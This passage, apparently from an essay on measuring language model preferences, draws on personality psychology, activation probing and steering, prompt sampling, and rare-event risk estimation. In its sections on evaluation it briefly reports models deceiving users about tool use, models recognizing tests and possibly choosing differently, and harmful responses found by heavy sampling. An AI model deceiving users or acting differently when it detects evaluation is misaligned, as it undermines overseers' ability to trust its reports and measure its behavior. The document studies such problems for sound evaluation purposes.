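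A model that switches between several rankings might choose the beach over the city two-thirds of the time, the city over the mountains two-thirds of the time, and the mountains over the beach two-thirds of the time. All three rates would be stable, but the model would have no overall favorite. Mazeika and colleagues rarely found such cycles in the largest models, so this extreme case is probably unusual. If the rankings mostly agreed, however, there would be few cycles, and the switching could easily go unnoticed.

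Researchers can also check whether the average predicts other behavior. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted the models' new choices between outcomes but not the quality of the models' work. Those models had a preference in the thin sense, but it affected only some of what they did.

Further training is the closest match to the week between Fleeson's measurements. A developer could measure a model's preferences, train it on something unrelated, such as programming, and measure them again. The averages might well change. Among the agents mentioned above, newer models planned more but scored lower on being responsible and energetic. The researchers suggest this may result from how developers now train agents.

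If the average stayed about the same after further training, that would show that the tendency doesn't depend on one exact set of weights. But a habit of answering "A" might also persist, so the researcher would still need varied prompts to tell a preference from such a habit. If the average changed, the model might still have had the preference before the training, just as people can lose a taste they once had.

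### A summary or a cause?

Even if a model passed all these tests, psychologists would disagree about whether anything needed to lie behind the average. *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) argues that a disposition is only a summary of how often certain acts occur. Calling Mary arrogant means that, over some period, she performed more arrogant acts than is normal. We can also use the summary to predict that she will go on doing so, much as an insurer predicts accidents from a driver's record.

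On this view, a disposition doesn't explain the acts it summarizes. Buss and Craik compare a dominant person to brittle glass, which shatters because of its molecular structure. Calling the glass brittle adds no further cause. Likewise, "she gave the order because she is dominant" explains nothing, since giving orders is part of what "dominant" summarizes. The explanation has to come from something else, such as her genes or her role in the group. Some philosophers instead identify the disposition with its cause, so that brittleness is a kind of molecular bonding.

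In the thin sense of preference, which fits the summary view, a model that picks trains 70 percent of the time prefers trains, at least over the prompts that the average covers. A model that picks at random has a stable rate of 50 percent, which correctly shows that it has no preference. The random chooser is therefore an objection to treating a stable average as evidence of a preference, but not to measuring preferences by averaging.

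An average is less useful for predicting choices when conditions change, because models can have the same average for different reasons. Suppose two models both choose trains over planes 70 percent of the time, one because trains usually produce less carbon dioxide and the other because it learned from travel writing that praises trains. If we tell both that a particular train burns coal and the alternative plane runs on clean fuel, the first should switch to the plane, but the second may not.

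Whole Trait Theory therefore describes both the behavior and the mechanisms that produce it. Ratchford and Jayawickreme (2025), in *Connecting theories of personality dynamics and mental computational processes*, count mental computations among these mechanisms in people. Buss and Craik would not object to looking for such mechanisms. They think psychologists should map the regularities first and then explain them, and the explanation may differ from person to person.

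### Doris's objection to averages

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about virtue. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) argues against the idea that character matters more than circumstance in how well people behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris accepts that people have "local" traits, such as eating moderately at home. The dispute is about global traits, such as temperance or compassion in general.

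Doris's argument starts from the standard that a compassionate person should act compassionately in nearly all the situations that call for it, even under pressure. We may expect this of a virtue, but Epstein and Fleeson claimed only that people differ from one another in lasting ways, which can be true even if nobody meets Doris's standard.

The next step in the argument is that behavior in one kind of situation is a poor predictor of behavior in another. This is fairly well supported when each situation is tested only once, as in Hartshorne and May's research. The evidence for it as a general rule is weaker, since Diener and Larsen found that some responses carried over very well between situations. Averaging over situations doesn't refute the claim, for the reason Mischel and Peake's side gave.

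Finally, a person with a high average could still do something terrible. If somebody were kind on 999 days and did something monstrous on the next, we would hesitate to call that person compassionate. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2017) reply in *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation* that averages predict extreme single acts very well, and that we can be confident that people with high averages don't commit heinous ones.

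A rough calculation supports much of the reply. Suppose compassion at single moments follows a normal distribution with an intraclass correlation of only .20, everyone varies by the same amount around their own average, and an act counts as heinous if it is at least three standard deviations below the average act. Someone whose long-run average is two standard deviations above the mean across people would commit about seven heinous acts in a million, compared with about 400 for a typical person and 9,000 for someone two standard deviations below the mean. So a trait that barely predicts ordinary acts can change the rate of extreme ones more than a thousandfold.

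The calculation assumes that the extreme act comes from the same mix of situations as the averaged acts. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, most participants kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Most of them had presumably been about as kind as their neighbors until then. An average over their ordinary lives would have included few or no such occasions, so it could not have ruled out what they did. Fleeson and Jayawickreme are right about rare lapses in familiar conditions, but Doris's objection still holds in unfamiliar ones.

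A model's average may also combine many narrow preferences, like Doris's local traits, that together look like one broad preference. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to give debts more weight when writing for Reddit.

### Preferences made on the spot

Some researchers doubt that people have most of their preferences before anyone asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often work out what they prefer while answering, and that the method of asking affects the result. In one experiment, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

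| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the gamblers named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent still priced the long shot higher.

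Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. In a later experiment, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like a movie pass instead of money.

These reversals are a problem for anyone who infers a preference from a stable average. Every time we averaged thousands of choices, we would find the two bets about equally popular, while averaging thousands of prices would always put the long shot clearly ahead. Both results would be reliable, but they can't both be the gamblers' real preference between the bets.

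The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with better controls and incentives, but failed. Later experiments did eliminate it in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Slovic also limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who has eaten both chocolate and vanilla ice cream for 30 years, for example, probably doesn't have to work out which they like better.

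Consistent answers don't show that a preference lies behind them either. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues think people often make a first valuation almost arbitrarily and then keep their later ones consistent with it.

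That explanation can't account for a model's consistency across separate conversations, because the model can't see its earlier answers. When Mazeika and colleagues found that one set of utilities predicted most of a model's choices, the consistency must have come from the weights and the prompts. In this respect, the model's consistency is stronger evidence of a preference than the students' consistency within a session.

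But the weights may contain a procedure for working out preferences instead of the preferences themselves. A pocket calculator gives 408 for 17 × 24 every time without storing the answer. In the same way, a model could work out the same preference in every conversation by estimating what a helpful assistant would say. A preference constructed in response to a question can therefore be stable, so stability can't show that the preference existed before the question.

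### Telling construction from a standing desire

A standing desire persists when nobody is asking about it. Doris's *Character and Consistency* gives a human example of a disposition that is present but doesn't show: someone may be friendly but too shy to ever act that way. Philosophers call this masking. An average over the person's behavior would show no friendliness, so a low average can't rule out a disposition, just as a stable average can't prove one.

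These results would help to distinguish the two accounts in a language model:

| Test | Constructed when asked | Standing desire |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for choices, ratings and prices | Each average is stable, but they disagree in predictable ways | All three give much the same order |
| Give a related task without asking about the preference | Little sign of it | It affects plans or advice |
| Remove whatever might be masking it | No consistent change | It appears without further hints or training |
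| Change the earlier part of the conversation | The preference changes easily | It mostly stays the same |

No single row is decisive. For example, a model could construct the same order whether it was choosing or pricing, and a weak desire might not affect its advice. Several rows together would be more convincing.

The current evidence is mixed. The inconsistent dollar values in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* favor the view that models construct preferences when questioned. So does GPT-4o's switch from national favoritism to "No preference" when Khan and colleagues added that option, although masking could also explain the switch. But models' preferences affected the donation advice that Slama and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4 also kept reading letters on its favorite topics when this cost more, which is harder to explain if it constructed its preference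 only for the original question.

Answers can also vary for several reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses this problem for the people whose ratings developers use to train models. A rater may construct a preference by weighing relevant considerations, have no attitude at all, or respond to wording and order. The same possibilities apply to a model, and in each case the average over enough answers would be stable.

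Swapping the options helps to identify the effect of order. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons. For horizons of one to five years, models from several families often changed their choice when the options changed places. The paper concludes that a model whose choice flips is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. That is right for the flipped choices but not for the whole model, which may have a clear preference at other horizons.

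### Can researchers find the cause inside the model?

Psychologists mostly have to infer the mechanisms from people's behavior, but researchers can look inside a language model, at least if they have its weights. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe predicts something, such as how much the model favors a task, from a weighted sum of these numbers. The probe's weights define a direction. Researchers can also steer the model by adding to its activations along some direction, then see whether its behavior changes.

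*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's activations to score it on the Big Five personality traits. Ma, Zhang and Weng prompt the model to act as high as possible on a trait, then as low as possible, and have another model rate both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They then measure how far the activations for a neutral prompt lie along the line from the low-trait activations to the high-trait ones. If the extremes score 10 and 90 and the neutral activations are 40 percent of the way up, the model's score is 10 + 0.4 × 80, or 42.

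These scores varied less than questionnaire scores when the researchers changed the prompts. For extraversion in a small Qwen model, the standard deviation over ten sets of prompts was 2.5, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for judged answers to open questions. But low variation doesn't show that a method measures anything, since one that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. The four methods' average scores also ranged from 43 to 67, and the main experiments didn't test which method best predicted behavior. Each new score is an average over many prompts, so, as with any other average, its stability leaves open whether a preference lies behind it.

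It's also unclear whether such a direction describes the model's own trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that trait directions in a model relate to each other in the same way as traits in people's ratings of fictional characters. The model has apparently learned which traits tend to go together. A novelist knows this too and can write a cruel character without being cruel. The directions may therefore represent what traits are like in general rather than the model's own personality.

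Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, show that changing such a representation doesn't always change the output to match. Their models had to name the Big Five trait that each questionnaire item measures, which is very different from having the trait. When the researchers altered units that responded selectively to one trait, a probe's reading moved to the intended trait more than 80 percent of the time in the best cases. The trait the model named changed less reliably, and sometimes it changed to an unintended one.

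Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested behavior more directly in *From Representations to Behaviors*. In one model with 8 billion parameters, they found internal features that responded differently to high and low expressions of a trait, even after they reworded the examples. They then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. Steering the extraversion feature one way raised the share of extraverted choices from 45 to 66 percent, and steering it the other way lowered it to 40 percent. The shares for openness barely differed, at 54 and 52 percent. The same changes also affected performance on social tasks in ways that partly resembled findings about people.

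This shows that a feature can influence behavior across situations, but not that it explains why the model normally acts as it does. Alcohol can make people more talkative, but that doesn't explain why one sober person talks more than another. To explain normal behavior, the researchers would need to measure the feature without steering it and use the measurement to predict which models or personas will act more extraverted.

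In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did both for preferences. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B and a larger Qwen model choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activations for each task. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. The correlations were still .83 and .87 when they left a whole topic out of the training.

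A probe might predict the utilities by recognizing the kind of task instead of how much the model favors it, so Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate program that represents the meaning of text. It predicted the utilities less well than the original probe. Under the "evil" persona described earlier, the original probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, while the second still scored harmless tasks higher.

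Steering gave the strongest result. The researchers added the preference direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 percent at one extreme to 99 percent at the other, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. So the researchers have found something inside this one model that both predicts its choices and can change them, which an average of its behavior can't show.

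Gilg and colleagues could not produce a similar effect in Qwen. This failure is hard to interpret because the direction that best predicts a model's preferences may be poor for changing them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) finds that the directions used by strong probes steer only weakly. Qwen may have a similar mechanism that this probe's direction barely affects. Gilg and colleagues also found that several unrelated directions could predict the same preferences, so even Gemma may not have a single preference direction.

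We can use the direction to measure how favorably the model represents a task, but not to learn why. In the example of the two models that choose trains, a probe might give the train the same high score in both, although only one responds to carbon emissions. The mechanism is therefore an incomplete explanation, and researchers would also need to trace which facts about the train raise the score.

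The changes between personas are relevant to whether the preference is a standing one. A probe trained on the default assistant partly predicted the choices of other personas created by prompting, including the evil one. But the probes did not transfer in either direction between Qwen's default assistant and a version trained to be a sadist. If the individual is the model, it seems to work out a new valuation for each character it plays, which is close to constructing preferences on demand. If the individual is the persona, the valuation could still be a standing one. To find out, researchers would have to keep the persona fixed and test whether the same valuation guides it in tasks where nobody asks what it prefers.

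## Which prompts should the average cover, and when does a single response matter?

A model's average describes only the prompts that went into it. Fleeson could sample the situations people met in daily life, but a model's prompts come from whoever is using or testing it. The tester therefore has to choose a prompt distribution, which is a defined population of prompts with a weight for each kind.

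### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how he tried it in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured the object. The 180 situations gave Brunswik some evidence of how well she judged size in ordinary life, which he could not have got by showing her lines on a laboratory screen.

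Brunswik accused other psychologists of scrutinizing how researchers chose a study's participants while generalizing freely from whatever situations the study happened to use. Decades later, Epstein made much the same complaint about laboratory experiments.

The choice of situations can change what researchers conclude about people. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, give an example from research on overconfidence, where participants answer questions such as which of two cities is larger and say how sure they are. When researchers drew pairs of German cities at random, participants got 71.7 percent right and their average confidence was 70.8 percent. On questions that researchers had selected, participants got 52.9 percent right with an average confidence of 66.7 percent. Selected sets tend to include more questions where the usual clues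 mislead, so people look overconfident on them.

Random sampling still requires choosing a population to sample from. In a later experiment, Austrian students compared US cities. Ten students saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and their confidence was 1.6 points below their accuracy. For another ten, the cities had more than 400,000 inhabitants, and their confidence was 12.1 points above their accuracy. These groups are small, but four further groups showed a similar difference. A tester who draws prompts at random from a badly chosen population can likewise get a misleading result.

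Brunswik (1956), in *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, admitted that full representative design would need larger projects than experimental psychology had ever undertaken. Cheap cameras have since made part of it easier. Rauthmann and Sherman (2016), in *Situation Change*, had 60 students wear small video cameras for 24 hours and record about 30 seconds of each new situation. The students recorded an average of 9.6 situations, with a range of 1 to 27, probably in part because they decided for themselves what counted as new. An afternoon at work might be one of ten situations but fill a third of the waking day, so its weight in an average depends on whether situations or hours are counted. Usage logs require a similar choice, since counting by conversation, by message or by user gives heavy users very different weights.

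People also seek out some situations and provoke others, as Rauthmann and Sherman point out, so the mix of situations in someone's life depends partly on that person. A sociable student's diary contains more parties because the student goes to more of them. But the mix of prompts a model receives depends mostly on who uses it and for what. No single mix belongs to the model, and the right one for a test depends on what the tester wants to claim.

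### Four populations of prompts

Recent evaluations have used four main kinds of population, and their averages support different claims:

| Population | What the average estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real usage logs | Typical behavior in one product over one period | Other products, later users, very rare events |
| Named contexts with equal weights | The average over the contexts on the list | How often each context comes up in use |
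| Machine-made paraphrases of one question | The answer to that question, with less influence from any one wording | Other questions and contexts |
| Prompts built to provoke failure | How often the model fails under that kind of pressure | How often it fails in ordinary use |

Usage logs come closest to Brunswik's method, because people wrote the prompts for their own reasons. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that Claude expresses, began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. It then kept the 308,210 in which the response depended more on interpretation than on fact. The filter makes sense for a study of values, but any average over the remaining conversations describes only 44 percent of the sample.

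In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations with an older model to forecast how a new one would behave. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They then counted how often it misbehaved in various ways, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools, and compared these rates with those in real traffic after the release.

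They also tried forecasting from "challenging prompts", real prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In the 13 cases where the two methods could be compared and a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction of the change right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times, about the same as chance. Prompts selected this way can also make a new model look better than it is, because some of the old failures happened by chance and even the old model would do better on a second try.

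When Williams and colleagues counted small changes too, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21, apparently because the test setup differed from the live product, not because the prompts were unrepresentative. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and programs that call the model directly. They warn that a forecast holds only for the kind of traffic they sampled.

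Another advantage of logs is that they don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9 percent of those from standard evaluations as evaluations, compared with about 5 percent of both real and simulated conversations. If a model chooses differently when it recognizes a test, adding more test prompts of the same kind won't remove the bias.

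Logs are hard to use for measuring preferences, though, because users seldom just ask a model to pick A or B. A tester would have to find conversations in which the model recommended one option over another, and many pairs of options would never come up.

Most outside researchers also have no access to a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Failure rates estimated from it were, on average, within roughly a factor of three of the real rates. The estimates were much worse for failures tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Few of the conversations they sampled resembled agentic work, since about two-thirds had at most two user messages.

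Equal weighting suits comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues gave each of their five contexts the same number of trials, so they could estimate each one about equally well. They left out legal, medical and research writing. An equal-weight average of the five is harder to interpret, because hardly anyone uses a model for news articles, Reddit posts, school essays and video scripts in equal parts. The average also depends on how finely the tester divides the contexts. Splitting news into local and national news would raise its total weight from a fifth to a third, even if the model behaved identically in both.

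Paraphrases support a narrower claim, that the answer to one question doesn't depend on a particular wording. Blumer and colleagues produced theirs in five rounds of ten, each time showing the model the existing versions so that it wouldn't repeat them. This probably made the later phrasings less natural. An average over all 50 gives equal weight to the most obvious wording and to wordings that few people would use. This is reasonable for testing whether a preference survives rewording, but less so for predicting what users will see.

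Prompts built to provoke failure are good for finding failures and for comparing models under the same pressure, but their average depends on how hard the tester pushed. One example is Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations meant to bring out dangerous behavior such as deception. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often a judge found any fault in their responses to ordinary WildChat conversations, and the ranking correlated at .97 with one based on Petri. They suggest that models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure, or that common mistakes, such as made-up facts, may account for much of Petri's average score. If the second explanation is right, averaging can hide rare dangers even in a test designed to find them.

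### When the weights decide the answer

Suppose a model picks the train over the plane in 80 percent of chats with travelers, 30 percent of magazine articles and 40 percent of business memos. A travel company uses it for these tasks in the proportions 60, 20 and 20 percent. The company's average is

.60 × .80 + .20 × .30 + .20 × .40 = .62

A publisher uses the same model in the proportions 10, 60 and 30 percent, and its average is

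.10 × .80 + .60 × .30 + .30 × .40 = .38

The company would report that the model prefers trains and the publisher that it prefers planes, although the model behaves the same way for both within each context. Weighting the contexts equally gives an average of exactly .50, which looks like indifference even though the model favors one option in every context.

All three averages are correct for their own mix of prompts. Reporting only that the model prefers trains, without stating the mix, would be a mistake. Giving the company more data wouldn't bring its figure closer to the publisher's, because the gap comes from how the prompts are weighted rather than from noise.

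Readers who have the results for each context can check whether different weights would change which option comes out ahead. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of those results, so if the model had picked the train more than half the time in all three contexts, no weights could have reversed the preference. When the results fall on both sides of one half, it helps to calculate the weights at which the preference reverses. If articles and memos have equal weight, the train comes out ahead whenever chats make up more than a third of the total.

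Even for a single product, the prompt weights should come with the date they were measured. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation, but changes in what people ask probably contributed too.

### Rare choices

An average can also be accurate and still miss the response that matters most. If a model makes a harmful choice with probability ε on each independent call, the chance of at least one harmful choice in n calls is

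1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = .001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful choice is 63 percent. Over a million calls, we would expect about 1,000 harmful choices. Yet these choices move the model's average by only .001, while the company and the publisher differed by .24.

The same average can come from very different risks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each prompt is to produce a bad response, then summarize the results in several ways. Here are their measures for two invented models, each tested on 1,000 prompts:

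| Measure | Every prompt fails 1 time in 1,000 | One prompt always fails, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | .001 | .001 |
| Failure rate on the worst prompt | .001 | 1 |
| Share of prompts that fail more than half the time | 0 | .001 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one call per prompt | .63 | 1 |

A developer might block requests like the failing prompt in the last column. That wouldn't help the other model, which could fail on any prompt.

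In safety work, there is a good case for judging a model by its rare or worst responses. As Jones and colleagues argue, a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high, and 999 sensible travel tips don't make up for one that sends somebody into a war zone. Rare mistakes also matter more when a model is widely used. A human adviser who sees ten clients a day for 40 years gives perhaps 100,000 pieces of advice, so will probably never make a mistake that happens once in a million times. A model that gives advice a million times a day would make it about once a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* similarly argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once so many people use a model.

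*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a quick test can miss many harmful responses. The researchers gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them. Llama at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than a similar Qwen model, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

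These results also show why one bad response is weak evidence about a model. The share of requests with at least one harmful response keeps growing as the tester collects more samples, much as Epstein's reliability coefficients grew with more days. A harmful response from the first try looks the same as one that took 10,000 tries, so a worst response means little unless the tester reports the number of attempts. Sampling at temperature 1 also gives some probability to a huge range of texts, so showing that a model can produce a certain response may not show much.

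We can't tell from one response how rare such responses are, even when we know the number of attempts. If a tester sees one harmful choice in 1,000 independent calls, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If the tester sees none in n calls, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since a rate of 3/n has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case. Sheahan and Carroll use this to calculate that 100,000 conversations will probably reveal a failure that happens 3 times in 100,000. By the same reasoning, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

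Measuring rare choices therefore requires a different method from measuring typical ones. With ordinary sampling, we would need about 250,000 samples to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error one-fifth the size of the rate. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain response, each appearance of that response counts as a thousandth. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling. However, the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders testing a commercial model usually don't have.

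Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from a small test. They transform its ten highest failure probabilities, fit a line to them, and extend the line to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same population, so researchers still need to choose that population well.

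Wording matters more for rare choices than for averages. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is a hundredfold increase in risk, but it moves the average by less than one percentage point. A set of paraphrases can therefore give a very stable average and still be much too small to find the wording that makes a harmful response more likely.

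A single response matters most when someone has claimed that a model never makes a certain choice, because one counterexample disproves the claim. A single response may also justify delaying a release if the choice is dangerous enough, until someone finds out how often the model makes it. When the choice is between a train and a plane, one response is almost no evidence of a preference.

### What to report

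A report on a model's preference should give readers enough to recompute the average for their own use and to judge what it might have missed. Here is how the travel company could report its result, assuming it tested ten wordings in each context and made 100 calls with each wording:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt population and weights | The company's requests in June: 60% chats, 20% articles, 20% memos |
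| Mean | Picks the train 62% of the time |
| Results by context | Chats 80%, articles 30%, memos 40% |
| Spread | Within each context, the rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points |
| Rare extremes | No dangerous recommendation in 1,000 calls per context |
| Uncertainty | 58% to 66%, for new wordings in the same three contexts |

The results by context are the most useful addition because they let the publisher apply its own weights instead of the company's. Trhlik and colleagues similarly ask researchers who make claims about a model's preferences to report the contexts that produced them. For rare extremes, the company should report the number of attempts and, if it finds a dangerous response, the prompt that led to it. If 1,000 calls produce no dangerous response, the rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 in any one context, and the ten wordings tested may not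 include a risky one.

The uncertainty depends on what the company wants to claim. If it ignored the differences between wordings, its interval would be only about 60 to 64 percent. Messing shows that such intervals become less trustworthy as a test grows, because they keep narrowing while the error from the choice of wording stays the same. To make a claim about contexts in general, the company would have to treat its three contexts as a random sample. The average would then be 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 100 percent.

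Some choices should be kept out of the interval. Messing recommends treating settings such as temperature and the scoring method as deliberate decisions and reporting how the result changes with each one. Whether the model may answer "No preference" should be handled the same way, because this choice completely changed GPT-4o's answers about human lives.

The company should also fix its weights before it sees the results, because in this example anyone who sets them afterwards can determine the result. Messing cites a reanalysis of research that used language models to label data. It found that deliberately picking the right model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by freezing their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates. A company that tests preferences could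 likewise publish its prompts and weights first, then check its average against the choices the model makes in use.
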